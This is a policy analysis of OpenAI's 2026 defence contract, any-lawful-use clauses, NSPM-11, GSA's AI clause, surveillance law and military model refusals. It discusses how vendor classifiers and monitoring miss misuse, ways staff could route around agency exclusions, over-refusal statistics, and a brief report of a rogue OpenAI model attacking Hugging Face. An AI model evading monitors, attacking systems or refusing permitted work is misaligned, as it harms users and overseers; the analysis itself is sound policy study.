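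Existing law has allowed a great deal of surveillance. *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* (Laperruque, 2026) cites a programme that collected Americans' phone records in bulk for a decade. Several other programmes gathered data on millions of people under Executive Order 12333, a presidential order on intelligence work that the contract names as one of its safeguards. The contract's references to law would let OpenAI object to a plainly illegal programme, but they add little protection where the government considers a programme legal.

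OpenAI says the contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so a later change in the law could not widen what the department may do. The published extracts only partly support this. They give a date for the department's directive on autonomous weapons, but cite it for its testing requirements. The clause on human control refers to "law, regulation, or Department policy" without a date. An unpublished clause may fix all these rules as they stood in February, but without one, the department could argue that "policy" means its policy at the time of use.

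### What the March amendments changed

Fortune (2026) reported that many AI researchers and policy experts criticised the deal. Altman admitted that OpenAI had rushed it and that it "looked opportunistic and sloppy". He went back to Emil Michael, the department's negotiator, and on 2 March OpenAI published two additional sentences. According to Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* (2026), the parties had agreed on them but not yet signed them.

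The first forbids the department to use the system "intentionally" for domestic surveillance of Americans. The second records that the department understands this to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including by using personal data bought from companies. The February text had mentioned only "private information". Axios notes that this wording would have left out the location, browsing and financial data that data brokers sell.

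Suppose an analyst at a military command near the Mexican border has bought location records for 400,000 phones. He asks the model which phones crossed a certain stretch of desert at night. He is looking for foreign smugglers, but some of the phones belong to American ranchers and hikers.

Under the February text, the department could have argued that the records were not "private information" because anyone could buy them, or that its monitoring was constrained because it covered only one stretch of desert. The March text closes the first gap by naming bought data. But the analyst did not set out to track Americans, so the department could say that any surveillance of them was not intentional. Jessica Tillipman, the procurement-law scholar, had identified this weakness in the word "intentionally". To show how much data it could affect, Laperruque cites US Special Operations Command's purchase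 of location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If only 1 per cent of them were Americans, the command would have obtained records on nearly a million Americans.

If the analyst types in one rancher's phone number to see where the rancher has been since April, the search is deliberate. But the government has long argued that "surveillance" means collecting data, not searching data it already has. The March wording makes that argument harder to use because it also covers "tracking" and "monitoring" and expressly mentions the "use" of bought data. OpenAI would have a good case if it learned of the search.

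The amendments did not replace the February clause, so its ban on unconstrained monitoring still applies even when nobody intended to monitor Americans. The new ban covers milder forms of surveillance, but only when they are intentional. Neither ban protects foreigners abroad, except by requiring the department to follow the law.

OpenAI's account of that law was unreliable. When a member of the public asked Katrina Mulligan, the company's head of national security, whether the department could obtain or analyse commercial data on a large scale, she replied that it had "no legal authority to do this". The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) points out that the Defense Intelligence Agency had bought Americans' location data without a warrant and told a senator that its lawyers had approved it. The new wording on bought data therefore matters more than her answer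 suggested.

### The promise about the National Security Agency

OpenAI also announced on 2 March that the department had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use OpenAI's services. This would be a significant limit, because those agencies do much of the surveillance that worried critics. But neither of the two new sentences mentions the agencies. The exclusion may be in an unpublished clause or only an assurance. Altman said that serving the agencies would require a "follow-on modification" to the contract, while OpenAI wrote in its post that it would require "a new agreement". Either way, OpenAI and the department could lift the exclusion by mutual agreement.

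Mulligan wrote that she "would want to work with NSA if the right safeguards were in place". When pressed on the wording, she replied, "I do not agree that I'm obligated to share contract language with you." Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, told The Intercept that he did not believe the exclusion was in the contract, because it would keep OpenAI's tools out of urgent intelligence work, such as work for the war with Iran. Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic helps fund.

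Intelligence staff might be able to get around even a binding exclusion. Laperruque asks whether they could use the system in a joint task force, or ask another part of the department to run a search for them. Local police similarly used Flock's cameras to run searches on behalf of immigration agents.

OpenAI was already working with the NSA's closest partner in the department when it announced the exclusion. Poulson reports in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that OpenAI had a $3.5 million contract to provide "AI platform training" to Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare branch. Paul Nakasone, who now sits on OpenAI's board, once led Cyber Command and the NSA at the same time. Cyber Command is not an intelligence agency, so the contract does not contradict the promise, but it shows why a limit based on an agency's name may not keep a system away from closely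 related work.

### Cloud hosting, safety software and engineers

OpenAI says its agreement has more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified AI, including Anthropic's. It relies on three safeguards besides the contract.

The first is that its models run only in the cloud and not on "edge devices", meaning computers in the field, such as those inside drones. This should stop a drone that has lost its connection from using OpenAI's models to choose a target. Cloud hosting gives OpenAI somewhere to run its monitoring software, but doesn't detect anything by itself. A weapon with a good connection could take instructions from a distant server, just as Ukrainian drones take them from a distant pilot through Starlink, so OpenAI is wrong to say that fully autonomous weapons would require edge deployment. Cloud hosting also doesn't prevent staff at a headquarters from using a model to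 draw up a target list.

The second safeguard, which OpenAI calls its safety stack, includes classifiers, programs that flag requests or answers that seem to break a rule. OpenAI says it has "full discretion" over this software and can update it. If the classifiers have access to the requests and answers, they could detect an obvious request, such as one for the home addresses of everyone who attended a protest, and might block the answer. They would have much more trouble with the border analyst's request, because a table of phone locations might not show who owns the phones or where the data came from.

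It is also unclear who sees the warnings and what happens when OpenAI's software blocks something the department considers lawful. The contract allows "all lawful purposes" but also refers to "safety and oversight protocols", so either side could cite it in a dispute. In its general principles for national security work, published in July 2026, OpenAI accepts that it may have limited visibility in "highly sensitive environments". It has not said whether it considers this deployment one of them.

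As a third safeguard, OpenAI promised to place security-cleared engineers with the government and keep cleared safety researchers "in the loop". A contract document dated 27 February and obtained by The Intercept describes the engineers' work as helping government staff install and use the system. They may work in "warfighting support settings", including the combatant commands.

An engineer at one of these commands could learn things that no classifier would detect, such as why an officer wants a list of names. But the engineer's job is to make the system useful to that officer, and nothing published gives engineers the power to stop a use. Secrecy rules might also keep the engineer from telling managers in San Francisco what the officer was doing, a problem Microsoft may have had with its cleared employees in Israel. And a few engineers could observe only a small part of a department with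 more than two million service members and nearly 800,000 civilians.

The same document has a section called "System Oversight", but the government blacked out all of it. The section might let OpenAI inspect how the department uses the models, or it might do something much weaker. The Intercept found no such section in the papers it received on Google and xAI, but it was still waiting for their agreements on classified networks. The comparison therefore does not yet show that OpenAI's terms are better.

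OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the safeguards revealed a violation. According to NDTV's *Sam Altman Tells Staff OpenAI Has No Say Over Pentagon Decisions*, Altman told staff, "You do not get to make operational decisions." He said the department would listen to OpenAI's technical expertise but did not want its opinion on whether a military action was a good idea.

### The request for "minimal refusal rates"

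In September 2026, The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) described another document from its lawsuit, amendment P00003 to the 2025 prototype agreement. OpenAI's deliverables included testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models", which the amendment defined as models that are "designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates". It did not specify which requests the models should stop refusing.

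There was good reason to think this was the signed contract. The Intercept had asked the department for final documents and told it to leave out drafts, and none of the papers was marked as a draft. A separate form, signed by both sides on 6 February, indicated that OpenAI had accepted an amendment numbered P00003 that day. The Justice Department lawyer who represented the Pentagon in the case also confirmed to The Intercept, when asked, that the document was the signed and executed version.

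Hours later, after the reporters had also contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told them to disregard the confirmation because the department needed more time to investigate. Nate Evans, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the document appeared to be an earlier draft from the department. "We rejected that language, the department agreed to remove it," he said. He also said OpenAI had never agreed to such a requirement.

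Trevor Tiedeman, a special assistant in the department, suggested there had been "stray voltage or wires crossing". He thought the document might be a draft but was not sure what it was or why the department had released it. He promised a full explanation, then stopped replying. Days later the lawyer said the document "was not the final version" and the correct one would follow, but gave no date. A department spokesperson, Jacob Bliss, then said the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI".

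Bliss's denial is narrower than Evans's. It covers only "active" contracts, and the parties signed a newer version on 27 February, so the phrase could have been in the earlier one. Evans denied that too. The form signed on 6 February shows that OpenAI accepted an amendment with that number, but not which text the amendment contained. The newer version has the same heading about Mission Models, but everything under it is blacked out. Releasing the final text of P00003 would show whether Evans is right.

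Both sides' accounts are consistent with the department having asked for such models, and Evans said directly that it had. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, thought the phrase probably meant "little or no safeguards". It could also mean something milder, such as a model that will discuss explosives with a bomb-disposal unit. OpenAI had said in February that it would not supply models with their "guardrails off", but supplying a model that rarely refuses might still be consistent with that statement if separate software checked its answers. The Intercept is suing OpenAI over its use of copyrighted articles, though this has no obvious bearing on where the document came from.

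### Do layers protect more than a policy?

OpenAI answers its critics by saying that other AI companies weakened their models' safeguards and then relied mainly on usage policies. Its own approach combines contract terms with software and people, so one safeguard may catch a violation that another misses. The comparison with Anthropic supports this argument, because Anthropic had a stricter policy but could not see the prompts or switch the model off. If OpenAI's classifiers work as it describes, they could detect some violations that Anthropic could not.

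Critics object mainly to the rules these safeguards enforce. EFF calls terms such as "intentionally" and "unconstrained" "weasel words", because their vagueness lets one side avoid responsibility for breaking a contract. A former Pentagon official who had worked on military AI told The Intercept that "intentional" was the "get out of jail free card". Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer, said only releasing the contract could clear up the doubts. He thought OpenAI might know that its red lines were "fake", or might understand its contract differently from the Pentagon.

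The two sides are partly arguing about different things. OpenAI has the better argument on detection, because a vendor has an advantage if it can monitor its system. But better monitoring does not fix a weak rule. If OpenAI's software flagged the border analyst's first search, the department could reasonably argue from the published text that the contract allowed it. OpenAI could still block the search under its own stricter red lines, but it would be relying on its discretion over the software, not on the ban in the contract. It has given no public example of doing so.

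The department's acceptance of these terms also suggests that they were less restrictive than Anthropic's. Laperruque found it hard to see why the department would punish one company for insisting on limits and then grant the same limits to another. Anthropic wanted two bans that would apply whatever the law allowed, while most of OpenAI's published limits follow existing law and policy.

### The principles of July 2026

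On 8 July 2026, OpenAI restated its limits in a set of national security principles, which also apply to its existing work with the department. The company calls the principles "an evolution in our approach". According to OpenAI, the principles do not categorically exclude intelligence operations or "offensive and defensive military operations", because the same operation can count as either. Uses related to targeting are "not categorically disallowed" but need closer review.

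The February red line ruled out using the technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". The July principles instead require "appropriate human judgment" over the use of force, which "does not require a human decision on every discrete system action". People must make informed decisions about the kind of target, the area, the duration and other constraints. A commander who understood and could manage the risks could apparently let drones attack any tank in a 20-kilometre area for six hours without anyone approving each strike.

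OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) says the contract's restrictions, including the one on autonomous weapons, are consistent with the new principles. They can be, because a contract may be stricter than a company's general rules. But the principles would allow OpenAI to permit more uses in its next contract.

In August OpenAI offered $5 million in training, technical support and credits to help public bodies oversee governments' use of AI. It wrote in *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026) that it does not oversee the government and should not. That is a fair view of a private company's role, but in February OpenAI had said its software would let it "independently verify" that the department was respecting its red lines. Under the August plan, the public bodies would keep the evidence and findings, and only authorised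 government officials would see them.

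## The any-lawful-use clause

By the time OpenAI signed its classified agreement in February 2026, the Department of Defense had decided to stop accepting limits stricter than the law. To avoid such limits, it chose the any-lawful-use clause, a contract term that lets the government use a system for any purpose the law allows, even one the vendor's policy forbids.

### The January memo

On 9 January 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave an under secretary 180 days, until early July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into all the department's contracts for AI services. The order was in one of three memoranda that Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes as a coordinated set. The AI strategy memo, as quoted in R Street Institute's *Tech leader*, requires models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military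 applications".

Defense One (2026) interprets this as a change of standard, so that a use of AI now has to meet only the legal test the department applies to any use of force, by a person or a machine, rather than a special, higher one.

The order covers every contract for AI services, so it presumably applies to integrators as well as the companies that train models. If Palantir agrees in its contract to allow the department every lawful use, it has good reason to avoid a model whose developer allows fewer uses.

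The clause also changes what can count as drift. Because the contract's limit is the law itself, no lawful use can breach it. The permitted uses can still widen if Congress, a court or the department itself changes the rules, and neither the vendor nor the customer has to sign anything for that to happen.

### xAI, Google and the June memorandum

Elon Musk's xAI and Google both reached agreements for classified networks in 2026. Google's agreement, reported in April, lets the department use Gemini models for any lawful purpose. Google had less to give up than Anthropic because it had dropped its pledges on weapons and surveillance 14 months earlier. In September The Intercept was still waiting for the department to release both agreements, so it is hard to say whether either company obtained a narrower promise in return.

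President Donald Trump extended the policy to the intelligence agencies on 5 June in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026). Barbee-Garrett, Crawford and colleagues (2026) write in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* that the memorandum seeks to compel AI companies to comply with the administration's policies. The January memo dealt with what a vendor may forbid, and NSPM-11 adds limits on what a vendor is able to do. Agencies must ensure, by contract "or other means", that no company has "the capability to prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that their personnel depend on.

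Read strictly, this rules out the kind of control that SpaceX had over Starlink in Ukraine. It might also rule out the safety software over which OpenAI claims full discretion, since blocking an answer prevents a use. But the list of forbidden powers ends with materially modifying a system "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". If those words apply to the whole list, a vendor could keep any block that the government had approved.

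The memorandum requires agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with the policy. This includes contracts on which the company is only a subcontractor, so a vendor can't avoid the rule by selling through an integrator. An agency head may grant exceptions of up to a year for work that national security requires.

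### The civilian clause

Civilian agencies nearly got the same rights. On 6 March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages the government's central purchasing schedule, published draft clause 552.239-7001. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have required the contractor to let the government use the AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". The licence would have been free of charge, and the contractor could not have withdrawn it during the contract.

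Under the draft, the system also "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the "discretionary policies" of the contractor or of the company behind the model. But nobody would have to retrain the model. GSA apparently wanted vendors to remove their filters and account rules but would tolerate refusals that came from training. The draft did not explain how to distinguish trained refusals from those caused by filters or account rules, although trained refusals usually reflect the vendor's policy too.

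An agency could have accepted a narrower licence, but only by agreeing with the contractor to revise it when they placed an individual order.

After strong criticism from industry, GSA published a new draft on 17 June. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, report that this draft dropped both the any-lawful licence and the ban on refusals. It would let the government use the system only for the purposes and scope of work in its contract or order, and only through commercially available features. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) also describes the draft as "pulling back" from the earlier licence.

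GSA issued the final text at the end of September through a class deviation, which changes the agency's buying rules before the formal process for amending regulations is complete. Contracting officers could use the clause at once, and it took effect on 19 October.

The final GSA clause almost certainly does not include the any-lawful licence. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an October 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley, and *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) both go through the main changes since June. Neither reports that the licence came back, and its return would have been the most important change for any vendor with a usage policy.

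The final clause still gives the government other kinds of leverage. Will reports that it may "suspend use of the LLM at any time". The June draft had allowed suspension only until the contractor fixed a performance problem. The government may also test a model for "unsolicited ideological content", a term that worries Corynne McSherry, the legal director of EFF. She says in *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) that "ideological" could mean very different things to different people. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology considers the final version much less open to political misuse than the drafts, but thinks an official could still try "to force the hand of a vendor".

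### How the clause overrides a vendor's terms

GSA's ordinary contract terms already cancel some vendor conditions, such as certain promises to cover the vendor's legal costs, even if an official has clicked "I agree". The AI clause extends this to any vendor term that conflicts with it. The March draft made the clause part of the schedule of supplies and services, which ranks first when the documents in a GSA commercial contract disagree. It also stated that the clause "controls" over any conflicting policy or commercial agreement, including those of a model supplier that never signed the contract. According to Wiley's alert, the final clause also takes precedence over conflicting policies and terms of service.

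Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document-analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The tool runs on another firm's model, which the company rents on click-through terms it cannot negotiate. The company would face conflicting demands if those terms forbade using the model to investigate individuals and the department wanted to screen veterans' claims for fraud.

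Under the March draft, the department would have had a licence for every lawful purpose, and the clause would have overridden the supplier's conflicting ban. The small company would have had to provide the screening and take responsibility for the supplier's compliance. But the supplier had no contract with the government and could still have closed the company's account, so the model might have stopped working even though the company was obliged to provide the screening.

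Under a licence like the one in the June draft, whether a supplier's ban on fraud screening holds depends on what the department ordered. If it ordered a tool for summarising claims, the licence gives it no right to screen them for fraud, so the ban doesn't conflict with the licence. If the order includes fraud screening, the licence covers that use and probably overrides the ban. Civilian agencies therefore have something close to a permitted-use category, but the customer writes it in the order instead of the supplier writing it in a policy.

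The clause may also make it harder for a vendor to notice misuse. The March draft required "eyes off" handling, so the vendor's staff could look at government data only to provide the service or respond to an incident. The final text adds a definition of "government usage context", which covers records that reveal how an agency works or support inferences about its non-public activities. Microsoft's second review of Unit 8200 relied on bills, emails and other business records of roughly that kind. A vendor to a US agency might be allowed to use such records to run the service but not to check how the agency was using it.

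### Buying Americans' location data

An any-lawful-use clause is only as strict as the law, and US law places few limits on data the government buys. Suppose that in March 2026 a military intelligence unit buys, without a warrant, a year of location records for two million phones in an American city. The seller is a data broker that got the records from weather and shopping apps.

*All Lawful Use*, an Astral Codex Ten guest post by anonymous authors who are not lawyers but consulted a specialist, treats *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) as the main exception to the government's freedom to analyse bought data. In that case, the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment generally requires police to get a warrant before obtaining a week or more of a person's location records from a phone company. The exception may be smaller than the post suggests. The police in *Carpenter* had compelled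 the company to hand over its records, and the Court did not decide whether an agency may buy similar records from a willing seller. The Defense Intelligence Agency's lawyers had approved such purchases.

Two surveillance statutes leave the same gap for data that the government buys. The Stored Communications Act limits when phone and internet companies can give customer records to the government, but it generally does not cover a broker that got its data from apps. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act requires court orders for wiretaps and other electronic surveillance, which do not include buying data.

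Executive Order 12333 and the department's procedures under it govern what the unit may collect and keep. The unit needs an authorised intelligence purpose, and the procedures restrict what it may keep about Americans. But the procedures treat information that anyone can buy as publicly available, which makes it much easier to collect.

The unit then asks a model which phones stopped near the gates of a military base and were also taken to a certain foreign consulate, and where those phones are at night. The unit can usually identify a person from their home address. Catching spies is an authorised purpose, so this search through two million people's movements is probably lawful.

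The unit would have a weaker legal case if it asked which phones had been at three protests outside the gates. The Privacy Act restricts government records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, and the department's procedures forbid collecting information solely to monitor protected activity. Because of the word "solely", a unit that can also cite a threat against the base could still collect the information. The Posse Comitatus Act generally keeps soldiers from arresting anyone the search identifies, but the unit may be able to pass the names to civilian police.

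An AI model changes none of these rules, but it makes searching cheap, and Astral Codex Ten argues that cost used to be the strongest restraint. An agency could search a month of text messages for a dissident's name, but the dissident's friends could avoid writing it. A model can work out whom they mean, and could also give every citizen a "presumed loyalty" score.

Under an any-lawful-use clause, the vendor has no contractual ground for objecting to the consulate search. A ban on mass surveillance might have covered the search, but the vendor never found out about it.

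### What Directive 3000.09 leaves open

There is even less law on autonomous weapons. Soldiers must obey the laws of war whatever weapon they use, but Astral Codex Ten reports no known act of Congress that specifically regulates autonomous weapons. The rules for these weapons are in Directive 3000.09, the department's own policy, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment".

The directive does not define "appropriate". The US government has called it "a flexible term" whose meaning can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even the functions of a single system. A ship's defence system that fires automatically at incoming missiles clearly meets the standard. A group of drones that hunts for radar trucks for two days might also meet it, if a commander had judged the area and the risks beforehand. The 2023 version also requires senior officials to review many such weapons before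 development and again before use, but the deputy secretary can waive these reviews when the need is urgent.

NSPM-11 ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days, by early September 2026, and to review it every year after that. Unless a contract specifies which version applies, an any-lawful-use clause incorporates each new version. The department could therefore be allowed in October to use a vendor's model in ways that were not lawful when the vendor signed in April.

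### Should vendors set limits that the law does not?

The government's best argument is that it answers to the public. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can cut off money for a programme, but nobody elected the head of an AI company. NSPM-11 bases public trust in the military on "an unbroken chain of command and accountability". Allison-Hope and Levine (2026) oppose the clause in *AI and the Dangerous Fiction of ‘All Lawful Use’*, but grant that it might seem rational for legal standards, and not shareholders or founders, to decide how governments use AI.

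Allison-Hope and Levine answer that national law can fall short of international human rights law. The United States has no federal privacy law, and Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies gather large amounts of Americans' data while watching foreigners abroad. They want companies to hold every government to human rights standards instead. The government could reply that a company's lawyers have no more democratic authority when they interpret a treaty than when they write a usage policy.

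That reply works well against a vendor that wants a say in operations. It is less convincing against one that declines to sell for certain purposes, since the government can still buy from another vendor. The appeal to elected authority is also weaker when no legislature wrote the rules, and neither Hegseth's memo nor Directive 3000.09 is a statute. If Congress had decided how much human control a weapon needs, the department could fairly tell vendors that the public had settled the matter.

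Allison-Hope and Levine also worry that a company that lets the US government use its AI for any lawful purpose will find it harder to refuse the same term in other countries, including those where the law allows much worse uses. The company could still decline to sell there, but it could no longer say that it always sets its own limits on use.

The government has a stronger argument when it says that vendors cannot approve uses one at a time, as Anthropic would have done under its offer of exceptions by phone. This problem arises mainly when the vendor offers exceptions, since a fixed ban requires no approval. But it can also be unclear what a fixed ban covers. An officer who wants to search purchased phone records at two in the morning needs to know whether that is "mass surveillance", and a military lawyer will be on duty at that hour when the vendor's policy team is not. Vendors could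 reduce this difficulty by defining their terms and giving examples in advance, though no list will cover every operation.

The government argues that existing law already binds it and that an any-lawful-use clause does not make any illegal act legal. An officer who spies on Americans illegally still answers to courts, inspectors general and congressional committees, some of which can read classified files that no vendor will see. Anthropic could not tell whether anyone was breaking its ban on mass surveillance, so it is unclear how much protection the public lost when the department refused to keep the ban.

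Critics doubt that the law alone can adequately limit how the government uses AI, partly because it lags behind the technology. Congress wrote the main surveillance statutes when searching millions of people's records took enormous effort, and the rules on buying data are still based on that assumption. The government can reply that Congress is free to pass new rules, but until Congress does, an any-lawful-use contract signed today allows searches that a vendor's ban could have prohibited.

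The public also may not know what the government considers lawful. After the attacks of September 2001, according to Astral Codex Ten, Justice Department lawyers claimed that the president had inherent power to authorise the bulk collection of phone and internet records without warrants. Many officials threatened to resign when they learned of the programme. It later moved under court supervision, and Congress eventually ended it. This correction took years, though defenders of the existing system can cite it as proof that the system corrects itself. For part of that time, outsiders could not read the legal opinion that determined what counted as "lawful". A vendor bound by an any-lawful-use clause would have had no basis for objecting and probably would not have known there was anything to object to.

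According to Astral Codex Ten, courts have mostly refused to hear challenges to the president's claimed powers over foreign intelligence because the people who sued could not show that they had standing. Someone whose phone was among the two million in the bought records would face the same obstacle, since the unit would not tell them their phone was included.

NSPM-11 forbids "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities", but does not restrict surveillance that is authorised and lawful. Small Wars Journal ranks this among the clearest civil-liberties commitments in any US policy on AI, but says the means of enforcing it are weak. An agency that makes an exception for a vendor at odds with the policy must report the exception in writing to two presidential advisers within 30 days. The memorandum sets no such deadline for reporting a search of Americans' data. It leaves reporting on AI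 use to a later policy, which the administration will write itself.

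## Refusals, special government models and downloadable weights

An any-lawful-use clause changes what a customer may do with a model, but not how the model behaves. A model trained to decline questions about explosives will still decline them after both sides sign. Because refusals are trained into the model, they persist even on networks the vendor cannot reach. But refusals depend on the wording of a request, while most use limits concern its purpose.

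### How training produces refusals

A model refuses when it declines a request on safety or policy grounds. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) distinguish refusal from deflection, in which the model changes the subject or offers only generalities, and from cases where the model lacks the information.

To teach a model to refuse requests, a developer collects examples that it should decline, pairs each with a suitable reply, and trains the model on the pairs until it replies similarly to similar requests. Another model can draft the replies. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) uses a prompt that instructs a model to analyse how and why a request is harmful and then respond appropriately. Its evaluation checks answers against 11 forbidden uses, including malware, fraud, physical harm and invasion of privacy.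 The list doesn't include war or intelligence work, although some military requests would fall under physical harm.

Some developers also train models on written principles. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a paper about refusals in mental health conversations, gives Constitutional AI and Deliberative Alignment as examples, and notes that in both, a language model still decides how to handle each request. Whatever the training method, the model learns a tendency to refuse some requests rather than a written rule that developers can look up, so they have to test it to find out which requests it will decline.

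A classifier, like those in OpenAI's safety software, is separate from the model, so the vendor can tighten, loosen or remove it without retraining the model. In FitzGerald and colleagues' main test, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet returned blank answers to 12.8 per cent of questions, probably because a classifier had blocked them. The researchers counted blanks separately from refusals because a vendor could remove a classifier fairly easily for a military customer. But a classifier works from much the same text as the model, so it is no better at detecting a purpose that the text does not reveal.

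### Forty phone calls

Suppose an officer pastes in transcripts of forty Arabic phone calls and types, "Translate these calls into English, summarise each one, and list the people and places mentioned." In the twelfth call, a man tells his cousin that he will be at the pharmacy after evening prayers.

The request and the correct summary would be the same for a court, an aid organisation or an intelligence unit. The court might need the translation because the man is a witness in a fraud trial. The aid organisation might be trying to find families who rang its emergency line. The intelligence unit might want to kill the man, for which it would need the pharmacy and the hour.

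If the vendor trains the model to decline this request, the court and the aid organisation lose the service too. Training it to ask about the purpose would help only with honest users, because the model cannot check the reply. The information that would settle the matter is spread unevenly among the parties:

| Party | What it can see | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The transcripts, the request and any standing instructions | Where the calls came from and what happens to the summary |
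| A vendor that hosts the model | The account, the time and the number of requests, and the text if its privacy terms allow | The officer's reasons and the other systems that receive the summary |
| A vendor whose model runs on a classified network | Little or nothing after delivery | The requests, and often who is making them |
| The customer | The source of the calls, the officer's task and the use of the summary | How the vendor trained the model |

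Only the customer can reliably tell whether the request is within the limit, and the customer is also the party that the limit restricts.

### The arithmetic of monitoring

Suppose a vendor monitors a government's requests to a model, as Narayanan and Kapoor suggested. The government sends a million requests a day, of which 0.1 per cent, or 1,000, are outside the agreed uses. A classifier catches 90 per cent of these but also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the legitimate requests. The vendor would then have 10,890 flagged requests to check each day, of which 900 would be outside the agreed uses.

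| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the agreed uses | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Within the agreed uses | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 alerts are true, or about 8 per cent. If the classifier blocked every request it flagged, it would stop 11 legitimate requests for each improper one. If people reviewed the alerts first, at five minutes each, the work would take more than 900 hours a day, or about 113 people on eight-hour shifts.

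A more sensitive classifier would hardly improve these odds. Even if it caught all 1,000 improper requests, only 9 per cent of alerts would be true. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1 per cent would help far more, raising that share to 47 per cent, but this is difficult when proper and improper requests contain the same words. The assumed 90 per cent detection rate is also optimistic for requests like the one about the forty calls.

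Grouping alerts by account makes some misuse much easier to find. Suppose 1,000 accounts each send 1,000 requests a day, and an ordinary account produces about ten false alarms. If one account sent 1,000 improper requests, it would produce about 900 alerts and stand out. But if every account sent one improper request, each would average about 11 alerts instead of ten, and nobody would notice. Such monitoring could catch a unit that has switched to forbidden work, but would probably miss a whole department that was gradually widening its use.

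On a classified network, the reviewers would need security clearances and enough knowledge of the mission to understand the transcripts. Few vendors could supply a hundred such people, and an intelligence service would be unlikely to admit them. The customer's own staff would probably do the reviewing, so the vendor would depend on them to report their colleagues. Even after reading all forty transcripts, a reviewer might have to ask the officer what the work was for.

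### How reliably models refuse

A use limit such as "aid paperwork only" requires a model to stick to one job, and models have done badly at this. *OffTopicEval* (2025) tested whether models given a specific purpose would accept requests within it and decline others, across several subjects and languages. Every model, even the strongest, fell far short of being reliable. Adding short reminders to the prompt substantially improved the results. An integrator could use such reminders to keep a model to its job more often, but it could also change the instructions that define the job.

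Models do much better when a request is openly unlawful. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes an experiment by Mavi, Găitan and Coronado, who gave eight models 322 prompts asking for help breaking the laws of war, such as advice on targeting civilians. Most models refused more than 90 per cent of them, and the best refused over 98 per cent. The framework paper calls these refusals encouraging but fragile, and says they may not last through long conversations or when a model acts with little supervision. An officer who wants forty calls translated may have no unlawful purpose, and one who does has no reason to mention it.

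Many models also refuse legitimate military questions. US Army veterans wrote 221 questions that soldiers might realistically ask and that a model was likely to refuse, for a study by FitzGerald and colleagues. Of 31 public models, OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano answered the fewest questions, at 1.5 per cent, and DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, answered the most, at 66.7 per cent. GPT-5.2 answered 4.2 per cent and Claude 4.5 Opus 39.2 per cent.

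The veterans chose questions that models were likely to refuse, so these figures do not measure how often models would refuse soldiers in ordinary work. The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which builds military models and benefits if general ones look unsuitable. Results also varied between question sets. Claude 4.5 Sonnet answered 46.6 per cent of the veterans' questions but 11.7 per cent of a separate set of 1,047 model-generated questions, some of them unanswerable. The answer rate for another model, Command R+, rose from 17.5 per cent on the first set to 56.7 per cent on the second.

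*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found hardly any refusals. It tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, the rules of engagement and military ethics, and the highest refusal rate was 1.7 per cent. GPT-5 Mini, which had answered just 3.5 per cent of the veterans' questions, got 94.3 per cent of the ARMOR questions right. The most likely explanation is the difference in questions. Johns and colleagues asked what the rules require and screened their questions for violence so that crude safety filters would not distort the results.

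Civilian users also meet unnecessary refusals. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) studied requests for help getting round rules that were unjust, absurd, imposed by an illegitimate authority or open to justified exceptions. Models refused 75.4 per cent of 14,650 such requests. In most cases they discussed why the rule might not deserve obedience, but this often did not affect whether they helped.

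Refusals can also push legitimate users towards another supplier. Reuters reported in August 2026 that Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, had used a Chinese open model to defend itself against an attack by a rogue OpenAI model. Restrictions on cybersecurity work had made the leading closed models unsuitable.

### Claude Gov and other government models

One response to unnecessary refusals is to adapt a commercial model for government customers. Anthropic introduced its Claude Gov models for US national-security agencies in June 2025. According to Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*, they "refuse less when engaging with classified information". The company lists strategic planning, operational support, intelligence analysis and threat assessment among their uses. Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security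 focus* (2025) reported that the models can run in top-secret environments.

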